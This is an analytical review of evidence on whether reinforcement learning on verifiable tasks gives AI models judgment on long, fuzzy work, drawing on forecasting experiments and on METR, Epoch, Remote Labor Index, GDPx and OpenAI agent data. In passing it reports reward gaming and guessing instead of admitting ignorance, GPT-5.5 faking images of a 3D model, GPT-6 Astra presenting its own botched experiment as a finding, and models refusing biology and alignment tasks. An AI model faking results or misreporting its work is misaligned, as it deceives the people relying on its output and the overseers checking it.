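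This experiment also had a problem with one step of GRPO, the division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 5%. The 5% forecast is better because it is closer to 3%. But with only two forecasts, the division always gives the higher-scoring one a weight of +1 and the other −1, regardless of how far apart their scores are. The event fails to happen 97% of the time, and each time the training pushes the model towards 0%. In the other 3% of cases, the training pushes it just as hard towards 5%, so overall the model moves towards the worse forecast.

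Without the division, the rare surprise counts for much more. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0% and 5% get Brier scores of 0 and 0.0025. If it does, they get 1 and 0.9025. The difference is 39 times as large when the event happens, which outweighs its rarity and pushes the model towards 5%. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts in the experiment were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, that share fell to 8%, but the model began to switch between English and Chinese and to write gibberish, so they had to add a separate penalty for nonsense.

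Scoring a forecast doesn't check the reasoning behind it, since a bad argument can lead to the right number. One of the Polymarket questions was whether London's highest temperature on a certain day would fall within a one-degree range. Such questions usually resolve "no" because many other temperatures are possible. A model can therefore improve its score by learning which kinds of questions tend to resolve "no", without learning anything about the weather.

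The method also has trouble with distant outcomes, though it turns some judgments about the near future into verifiable tasks. Turtel and colleagues had the model forecast events between a few days and several weeks ahead. They used only events that took place after its pretraining data ended, because it might have remembered earlier ones. To train a model to judge which research projects will succeed in five years, a developer would have to either use a model whose knowledge ends at least five years ago or wait five years for the results.

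### How far to trust the measured gains

In their paper on the hidden costs of RLVR, Tu and colleagues argue that many published gains come partly from how researchers measure them. Some comparisons give the trained model more tries than the original model. Scores also depend on prompt wording and on which version of a test is used. When Tu and colleagues re-tested published models under uniform conditions, one model's score on the 2024 AIME dropped from 46.7% to 30.9%. Other scores barely changed or went up, so the errors don't all favour the trained models.

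Leaked test questions are a bigger concern for the experiments above. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem's text, and Qwen3-14B-Base still answered 58% of MATH500 problems correctly. It answered none correctly on the newer 2025 AIME, so it had probably seen many of the MATH500 problems in pretraining. Yin and colleagues used smaller models from the same family, so training may have helped them recall answers as well as work them out. Their results on the 2026 AIME are consistent with this. With 32 tries per problem, the original model solved 36.7% of the problems at least once, the mathematics-trained model 30% and the chat-trained model 26.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the trained models solved just two or three fewer than the original, but there is no sign of new ability.

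The grader on fuzzy tests is usually another language model. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes, such as the order of the options, can shift such a grader's scores by as much as the gains researchers report. When Yin and colleagues had a second model grade some of their results, the AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat practice and from 29.9 to 8.9 for mathematics practice. Chat practice still scored higher, so we can be fairly confident that it helped more, but not about how much more. A human panel might disagree with both graders, especially if they share the reward model's biases.

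Training with answer checks can also teach a model to stop admitting ignorance. A wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so guessing can only raise the score. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Both were about 17% accurate on the questions they both attempted. DeepSeek's R1, which is much larger than these two models, also answered more questions than DeepSeek's V3, but it was more accurate on the shared ones too, at 35% against 28%. Guessing would do more harm in fuzzy work, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months. A forecasting reward discourages guessing because overconfidence lowers the score.

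### From short tasks to longer ones

Other experiments keep the task verifiable and test whether practice on short tasks helps with longer ones. "Long" can mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once and what it can remember between sessions vary independently.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the cost of training rises with the number of steps. They generated logic puzzles in which a model reads a list of facts and rules about invented properties and picks the one conclusion out of four that follows. They could set the depth of the proof, *D*, and how rich the logic was, from simple "if-then" rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Then they trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles up to each depth and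 counted the training steps, *T*, that it needed to reach 90% accuracy. The results closely followed a power law:

*T* = *a* × *D*^γ

Here *a* is a constant, and the exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many training steps in the simplest logic and about six times as many in the richest. If the law held at greater depths, ten times the depth would take about 11 times as many steps in the simplest logic and about 400 times as many in the richest.

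That growth is steep, but far slower than the exponential growth one would expect from the argument from rare success. But the puzzles largely avoid the problem of rare success, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so training always had some successes to reinforce.

Training on puzzles of rising difficulty helped, as its supporters would predict. In the logic with "if-then" and "and", γ was 1.33 when the puzzles gradually got deeper, 1.70 when all depths were mixed from the start, and 2.36 when every puzzle had the full depth. In the richest logic, gradual training lowered γ from 2.60 to 2.30, which would halve the training needed to go ten times deeper.

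Models trained on puzzles up to a depth of 12 or 14 in the richest logic could solve somewhat deeper ones, but they did no better than chance at about three times the training depth. Training on the richest logic also raised the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%, while with the simplest logic the average levelled off at around 52%. Variety in the training seems to have mattered for transfer at least as much as the amount.

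*h1* (2025) tested gradual training in a setting where lucky guesses help less. The researchers chained simple problems so that each depended on the one before, rewarded only the final answer, and made the chains longer as the model improved. The model also got better at unfamiliar reasoning tasks and at tests with long texts. Its lead over other models persisted when all of them got many tries, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems that had been out of reach. The paper's theoretical analysis found that gradual training needs exponentially fewer attempts than starting with full-length chains.

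Results for agents are more mixed. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes experiments with Sudoku, sliding-block puzzles and web navigation that varied the number of actions while keeping the reasoning equally difficult. Increasing the length was enough to make training unstable. Training became stable again when the agent could combine several actions into one or when the goal was split into subgoals, and agents trained this way could often handle longer versions they hadn't practised. By contrast, in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to complete the shortest workflows perfectly but completed only five of 20 that were twice as long and none that were four times as long. It had learned by imitating examples instead of by trial and error, which may explain the difference. An eight-billion-parameter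 model that practised at each length completed all 20 workflows at every length, so the longer tasks could be learned.

There is also evidence that summaries can help a model work on a problem for much longer than it did in training, at least in mathematics. For *Reasoning Cache*, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary, using 16,000 tokens per problem. Its score on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition, rose from 40% to 70% when it could use 512,000 tokens in the test.

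*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing transfer between kinds of long work. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model on long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such tasks, rose by 14 points to 55.8%. The model also improved on all four benchmarks of office automation, customer service and similar work, so some of what it learned, perhaps keeping track of a goal and reacting to unexpected results, was evidently useful outside the command line. But benchmark customers don't react quite as real ones do, and following a customer's request through to the end takes less judgment than deciding what a company should sell.

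Almost none of this evidence comes from models of frontier size. Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which is already two years old. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs used about 61,000 attempts and took around three hours on one machine with eight chips, while DeepSeek's 2025 reinforcement learning run used about 5.3 million attempts. Wang and colleagues say that their power law still needs testing on much larger models, and a plateau at four billion parameters could disappear at a trillion.

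### Which accounts the results favour

The experiments best support the domain-by-domain account. Small models got much better at conversation and forecasting when researchers gave them a training signal for that specific task, even a crude one, and a few thousand prompts were enough. This also supports Toner's guess that small sets of examples could help a lot. But each of these signals came from people's existing preferences, a collection of good answers, or events that played out within weeks. None of the experiments produced a signal for long tasks whose value takes years to show, so the account's hardest cases remain untested.

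In the mathematics run, the AlpacaEval score rose to about 30 and then stayed flat. This looks like partial transfer with a low ceiling, but it would also fit Ruthenis's version of the confinement account, with a one-off gain of fixed size. The Llama results are closer to confinement, since mathematics practice barely improved conversation. The agent whose gains carried over from command-line tasks to customer service is evidence against the strict form of confinement.

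The experiments give little support to broad transfer, which predicts that conversation would keep improving with more practice at verifiable tasks, because it did not keep improving. Supporters can reasonably object that nobody expected a four-billion-parameter model to learn judgment from school competition problems, and that any benefit from training on months-long proofs would appear only in much larger models. The experiments have even less bearing on research feedback, which depends on how much AI speeds up the search for training methods like these.

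## How do models perform on long work that calls for judgment?

To learn how frontier models handle work that no computer can grade, researchers have to give them such work and have people judge the results. Experiments on small models can't show this. Testing this way is slow and expensive, so few such tests exist. Most of their tasks are also hard for several reasons besides fuzziness.

### Designing evaluations for METR

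METR's November 2026 update included a few judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff scored the designs on whether METR could use them in its own research. A good evaluation tells researchers something about a model that they didn't already know, and they may not find out whether it does until they have built and run it.

Press reports of the result sound contradictory. Newsroom America writes that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. But both also quote METR's milder description of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

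The two descriptions are consistent if the bar is roughly the point at which a design becomes worth METR's time. In that case, the best designs were close to the bar, but none was good enough for METR to adopt. "None was useful" would fairly describe what METR could do with the designs, but it leaves out a clear improvement within a year.

Some of the shortfall may come from lacking context that METR's staff have, such as which questions they are trying to answer, which evaluations they already have and which ideas they have tried and dropped. A capable outsider with the same instructions might also propose things METR didn't need, just as outside contractors were much slower than METR's own maintainers at fixing its code.

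An earlier METR test is easier to interpret because the same model did two kinds of task. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous tests. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Poor programming skill is unlikely to explain the second result, but one open-ended task isn't enough to show how large the weakness is.

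METR has kept such tasks in its later evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used one called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR had access to the model for only ten business days and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Tasks that a computer can score are much easier to run in so little time.

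### Rating philosophical arguments

In the other judgment task that the press described, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a dataset for scoring such arguments in September, when it evaluated Mythos 5.1 and, as METR (2026) reports, Opus 5.5. The November task was probably the same or similar.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for measuring reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one. For example, nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people can often agree on whether a particular objection to a particular defence of utilitarianism succeeds. The researchers therefore collected 951 objections of this kind and had people with expertise rate them.

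One item concerns the philosophical claim that no statement about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is. An imaginary opponent offers a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. A better critique is that the second premise implies we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

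Cooper and colleagues have two ways of scoring a model. The simpler one looks at every pair of critiques of the same position and checks whether the model ranks them in the same order as a human rater. If *h*ᵢ is the human's overall score for critique *i*, the model's error on that position is

error = (sum of |*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ| over the pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the human scores for three critiques are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. A model that swaps the last two has an error of 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the first two instead, the error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. So ranking a mediocre critique above a good one adds more error than misordering two mediocre ones.

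These tasks are fuzzy but short. A rater needs about 5 to 15 minutes for a brief critique, and everything relevant is on the page. A long project, an unfamiliar workplace or a small budget can't explain a model's poor performance, so these tasks isolate judgment unusually well.

It still has flaws, some of which favour people and others models. To find difficult critiques, the researchers had language models write a large number, asked their best AI judges to rate them, and kept many on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The set therefore contains more critiques that models misjudge than a random sample would, and may exaggerate their disadvantage. But the weak critiques are disproportionately machine-written, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style.

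A model's score mostly measures how well it agrees with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The most prolific of the other raters rated only 211. Raters sometimes disagree about particular qualities of a critique but agree on its overall score. For example, four of them rated the strength of one critique of approval voting between 0.55 and 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35.

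The researchers' tests of 2025 models contain evidence for both sides of the transfer debate. Models with better general abilities also rated arguments better, as the broad transfer account would predict. But letting a model reason at length before it answered usually didn't help. Training on mathematics and code has greatly improved this kind of reasoning. If such reasoning helps little with judging arguments, the improvement across models may come more from pretraining than from that training. Part of the problem was that models often reached a verdict without much reasoning. When the researchers showed a model some examples first, it reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of its mistakes.

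### A constant gap or a growing one?

Kinniment and colleagues at METR also found that agents did worse on costly tasks than on cheap tasks of the same length, but that the agents' time horizons on the two kinds doubled at similar rates.

The gap in time horizon between hard-to-check and easy-to-check tasks can be large without growing. Suppose agents' horizon on hard-to-check tasks is always a quarter of their horizon on easy-to-check ones. A factor of four is two doublings, so at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon on hard-to-check tasks about seven months later than on easy-to-check ones.

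If the costly horizon doubled every five months instead of every 3.6, the gap would grow from a factor of four to more than ten within 18 months. A constant gap looks like the broad transfer account and a widening one looks like the partial transfer account, but both start at the same factor of four.

A similar rate of growth is therefore only modest evidence for broad transfer, because a small difference in doubling times takes a long time to show. If the horizon on costly tasks doubled every 4.2 months, the gap would widen by a factor of only about 1.4 in a year. If the kind of error ErnestScribbler considered in the human times affected only the costly tasks, it would change the gap's apparent size by a factor of 2.3, but an error that grew over time could hide the widening.

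An expensive task isn't necessarily a fuzzy one. An agent may use thousands of dollars of computing to train a language model, and a program can still measure exactly how good the result is. High costs do make it harder to learn by trial and error, since the agent can't afford many attempts. This is one way real research differs from a benchmark, but having few attempts is different from lacking taste.

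METR's older work on messiness is more relevant to this question. Kwa and colleagues also found a gap there, with models doing worse on messier tasks, but it didn't clearly widen over time. However, a computer could score all of those tasks.

Agents have more trouble meeting people's standards than the messiness of the tasks alone would suggest. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

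In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades an AI-written change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, 49.1%. In METR's earlier SWE-bench review, about half of the changes were acceptable, but METR counted only changes that had already passed the tests, and its tasks were different. The similar figures are therefore not evidence that nothing has changed since that review.

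It is also unclear how far 49.1% is from what a good programmer would score. In METR's review, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes too. If Cognition's grading is similarly strict, people may not be able to get a perfect score either.

### Trying to automate a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against rubrics based on what it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that it was fine to hand the task over to the model.

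In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. They may also have scored their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

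A little arithmetic shows how a respectable rubric score can go with almost no acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and the result is acceptable only if it meets all of them. If a model meets each item independently with the same probability, its chance of producing acceptable work is that probability to the tenth power:

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
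|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The rubric items are not actually independent, since a model that misunderstands the assignment will fail several at once. But the example shows why rubric scores can improve steadily while people who need finished work see almost no progress until the acceptance rate suddenly starts to rise.

The most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and produced numbers, so catching the mistake depended less on programming skill than on looking at those numbers and suspecting that the experiment was at fault.

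Another failure involved taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model produced a chart cluttered with too much information. A designer at Epoch made a clean, simple one. Missing context doesn't explain this failure well, because the model had examples to copy. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a pattern from examples or making judgment calls.

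Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because it was too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks once models master them makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it keeps the average score down and makes later rounds harder to compare with earlier ones.

Newer models have not changed the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of the six models in a further round of testing met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capabilities.

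### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Human reviewers compare an agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

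When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The July 2026 update raised the record to 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

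Better models were only part of the reason. The new setup included a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more per token.

The critic agent supplied some of the feedback that a test suite gives a programmer, but AI judges were not reliable enough to replace human judges. Automatic judges calibrated on older models scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at around 20% each, which was nearly three times the human score for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 times the human score for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

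This is a serious obstacle for the domain-by-domain account. A developer who trained agents with such a judge would reward some of them for faking the images. However, the judges ranked the models roughly correctly, so they did detect real differences in quality, and a better judge might be achievable.

A client's taste matters in many of these projects, but an agent also has to work with professional software and deliver files in the right format, so the remaining 84% shouldn't be read as a measure of poor judgment. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6% of failures in the index's early results were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A client can't use a video that stops halfway through, for example, whatever its artistic merits.

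Task length doesn't explain the scores well either. According to 新智元, longer tasks are harder for AI in areas such as programming, but this pattern didn't hold on the index. An agent might finish a week-long web application project and still fail at a short animation. We therefore can't convert 16.1% into a time horizon to compare with METR's.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Models score even lower on GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

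These numbers mostly reflect how SemiAnalysis built the benchmark. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks at the limit of what the best models can do, and they explain why it takes expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that such models solve less than 20% of the time. A benchmark made only of such tasks will have a best score below 20%, whether the tasks call for judgment or only a lot of difficult engineering. Next year's models may score 80%, and SemiAnalysis could then write a harder version on which the best score is again near 12%.

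Safety filters also lower some of the scores. Models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (work on making AI behave as intended), and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Kan and colleagues therefore give a second ranking that excludes these fields.

Every model scored zero in finance and law, so we can't tell whether they narrowly missed or were far from succeeding. That makes the zeros weak evidence that models lack judgment in the fuzzier professions. The differences between models in other fields are a little more informative. GPT-6 Astra clearly led on AI research and Opus 5.5 on chip design, which fits the view that abilities depend partly on what each company trains for.

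### What these tests have in common, and what they don't

The tests differ in how much of their difficulty comes from judgment:

| Test | Where judgment comes in | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments | Deciding whether an objection succeeds | Researchers chose some items because AI judges struggled with them |
| Designing evaluations | Deciding what is worth measuring | Knowing what METR needs and already has |
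| Epoch Automation Reports | Planning research, interpreting results, choosing what to leave out | Gathering context, using tools, meeting every item of a rubric |
| Remote Labor Index | Satisfying a client | Professional software, limited budgets, all-or-nothing grading |
| GDPx | Varies by field | Authors aimed for tasks that models fail, and safety filters block some answers |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Writing code that a maintainer would want to keep | The programming itself |

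The argument ratings are the best evidence of a gap in judgment itself, because length, cost and missing context don't affect them. Mythos 5's poor choices on an open-ended task and Astra's misreading of its own failed runs are further evidence. Both models are strong at technical work, but they failed when they had to decide what mattered or what a result meant. The samples are small, but it would be odd if all these results were flukes.

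The Remote Labor Index shows that agents still fail at most complete freelance projects, which matters to employers. GDPx shows that experts can still write tasks that every model fails. Neither result does much to show whether the models fail because they lack judgment. FrontierCode partly tests judgment, since a maintainer can reject a change because it is clumsy or because it doesn't work.

These tests also leave out the hardest kind of fuzzy work, such as choosing a research direction for a year and revising it as results come in. Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects end with something that an expert can judge within hours or days.

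### Is there a trend yet?

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to providing one. Its best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months. That would mean doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's time horizon. But from 16.1%, the score can double fewer than three more times before reaching 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. The agents' setup and budgets also changed between rounds. Opus 4.8, on the smaller budget, scored only about three times the original record, so the growth rate depends heavily on which of the new results we use.

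On the evaluation-design task, models' grades rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. This improvement counts against a strict version of the confinement account, unless developers trained their models specifically for such work. The two grades don't show how fast models improved, because nobody knows how many grades would fit between them or how far above the bar a good human design would be.

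In an earlier result from Epoch, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Ho counted finished tasks, and by that measure the newer models also failed every task that Epoch kept in the test. Their 65% is a rubric score, so comparing it with Ho's result would overstate their progress. GDPx and FrontierCode 2.0 are too new to have earlier results for comparison.

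The evidence that AI progress has sped up comes mostly from verifiable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, possibly because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setup. But the data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

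Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR has few judgment tasks, and most of the human times in its new suite are estimates. The best models have improved at some fuzzy tasks but still do worse than people on them. We don't yet know whether the gap between their abilities on verifiable and fuzzy tasks is growing.

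## What happens when AI companies delegate their own research to agents?

METR and Epoch could test models on only a few realistic research tasks, because people had to prepare each one and judge the result. AI companies have far more tasks to study, since their researchers hand real work to agents all day and the companies can look up how it went. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described this work in some detail, and on November 18 OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. Records of this work also bear directly on the research feedback account, which holds that AI will speed up research enough to find the methods that fuzzy tasks need.

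### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates for two bands of task length:

| Estimated human time | Success without human help, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) mistook the same kind of band of hours in the September report for the time the agents took.

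For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions and decide whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome the agent could find, and left out uncertain cases. This favours verifiable work, because the record of a bug fix may show that the tests passed, while a suggestion about which experiment to run next often leaves no record of whether it was right. The success rate on everything researchers delegate could therefore be quite different, and probably lower. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of this may not apply to the newer figures.

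An AI judge can also score work too highly, as the Remote Labor Index's automatic judges did. If this error was about the same in March and October, it affects the trend less than the level.

In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November rates count only successes without help. If that proportion still held in October, the 35% success rate without help would mean that agents and researchers together succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks. An employer who wants to replace researchers cares about the rate without help, while one who wants to speed them up may care more about the combined rate.

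Changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the rise since March, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose agents always finish 60% of routine tasks and 10% of all others. If the share of routine tasks went from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would go from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could have contributed, since researchers learn from experience which tasks to hand over.

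The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. The September report found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks over time, and people tend to give harder work to an assistant who has done well. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

OpenAI's other measures mostly show how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later average of 5.7. The August figure measures running time, though Kahn calls it "research output", and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025.

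### Does success follow verifiability?

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that, from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports the same split in TechRadar but calls the failed tasks "complex" inference coding, a word EconoTimes doesn't use.

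This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if success depended only on how well the work can be checked. Serving code can be checked unusually well, because a program can compare the new version's answers with the old version's and measure how fast it runs. Deciding whether an odd bump in a training curve is worth worrying about takes more judgment.

Several things could explain the reversal. A verifiable task is easier to train for but can still be very difficult. Code that serves a frontier model to a billion people, for example, has to work on a great many chips at once. Testing that code properly may also take a lot of expensive hardware, which would make verification slow and costly.

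Monitoring may also be easier than it sounds, because most of the time nothing is wrong. Suppose three quarters of an agent's checks are on healthy runs, and it always recognises that they are healthy. Even if it catches only a fifth of the real problems, it will be right 80% of the time. An agent could therefore have a high success rate and still judge poorly in the cases that matter most.

Failures are also easier to see in code. A broken server crashes or gives wrong answers, but if an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, nobody may ever notice. If the classifier missed more of the failures in monitoring, part of the gap between 79% and 25% comes from how OpenAI measured success. The two kinds of work differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about whether training on verifiable tasks produces judgment.

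The fuzziest work hardly appears in these success rates. For the September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's scheme to sort the agents' output into the phases of AI research. The phases run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens agents wrote.

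Tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit on one line while the project's code fills thousands. But OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers may keep these decisions because agents make them badly, because the researchers enjoy making them, or because the company wants people in charge.

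### Why are benchmark horizons so much longer?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside the companies contradict the famous forecasts. His calculation compares two horizons at 80% success:

1. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.
2. He converts the score into the time horizon that METR's method would be expected to give.
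3. From company data, he estimates the length of real internal task on which agents succeed 80% of the time.
4. He divides the benchmark horizon by the internal one.

For the models the companies were using, Naam gets a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The Google data come from the documentation of its Gemini 4 Argon model. He also compares the internal horizons with that of the best model on September 1, which he estimates at 26.7 hours, and gets ratios of 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots those horizons by factors of 111 and 114.

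As a rough check, we can treat the two bands in OpenAI's November report as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the bands on a logarithmic scale, and fit the kind of curve METR uses. For October, this gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. For March, it gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes.

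At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. At 80% success the horizon hardly grew, and Naam's claim that the gap is widening is about the 80% horizon. How fast real-world progress looks depends heavily on which success rate we choose.

Both bands also had success rates well below 80%, so to get an 80% horizon from them we have to extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Agents' success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which makes the October curve flatter and lowers its 80% horizon. METR had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

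### Three objections to Naam's comparison

One of three objections that Naam answers in an addendum is that ECI may be the wrong index. Hours grow exponentially with the index, so a small error in a high score can become a large error in hours. METR's measurements suggest that this conversion error isn't the problem with the ratio of 33. METR put the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours in November. In its original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it should now be around seven to ten hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies about 6.6 hours, just below that range. His 26.7 hours for the best model looks much too high by this standard, and so do the ratios of 133 and 177 that he derives from it.

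Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. If its models produced the best benchmark results, comparing those results with what agents do at OpenAI and Google is unfair. This could explain some of the difference between 133 and 33, but not the 33 itself, because Naam matched the models for that comparison. Outsiders can't check whether agents do better inside Anthropic, because it has published less about them. Naam thinks the company has a duty to release such data.

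The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a training method work when the idea behind it is wrong. Benchmark makers try to remove impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% success, so the 80% horizon would be meaningless.

We can see how much this matters by assuming that a fixed share of tasks is impossible and fitting the curve to the rest:

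| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the others, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon tripled in seven months, about as fast as doubling every 4.3 months. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the horizon's slow growth as well as its low level. But we don't know the true share, and 30% would be a lot. Even at 30%, Naam's benchmark horizon would be about five times the internal one.

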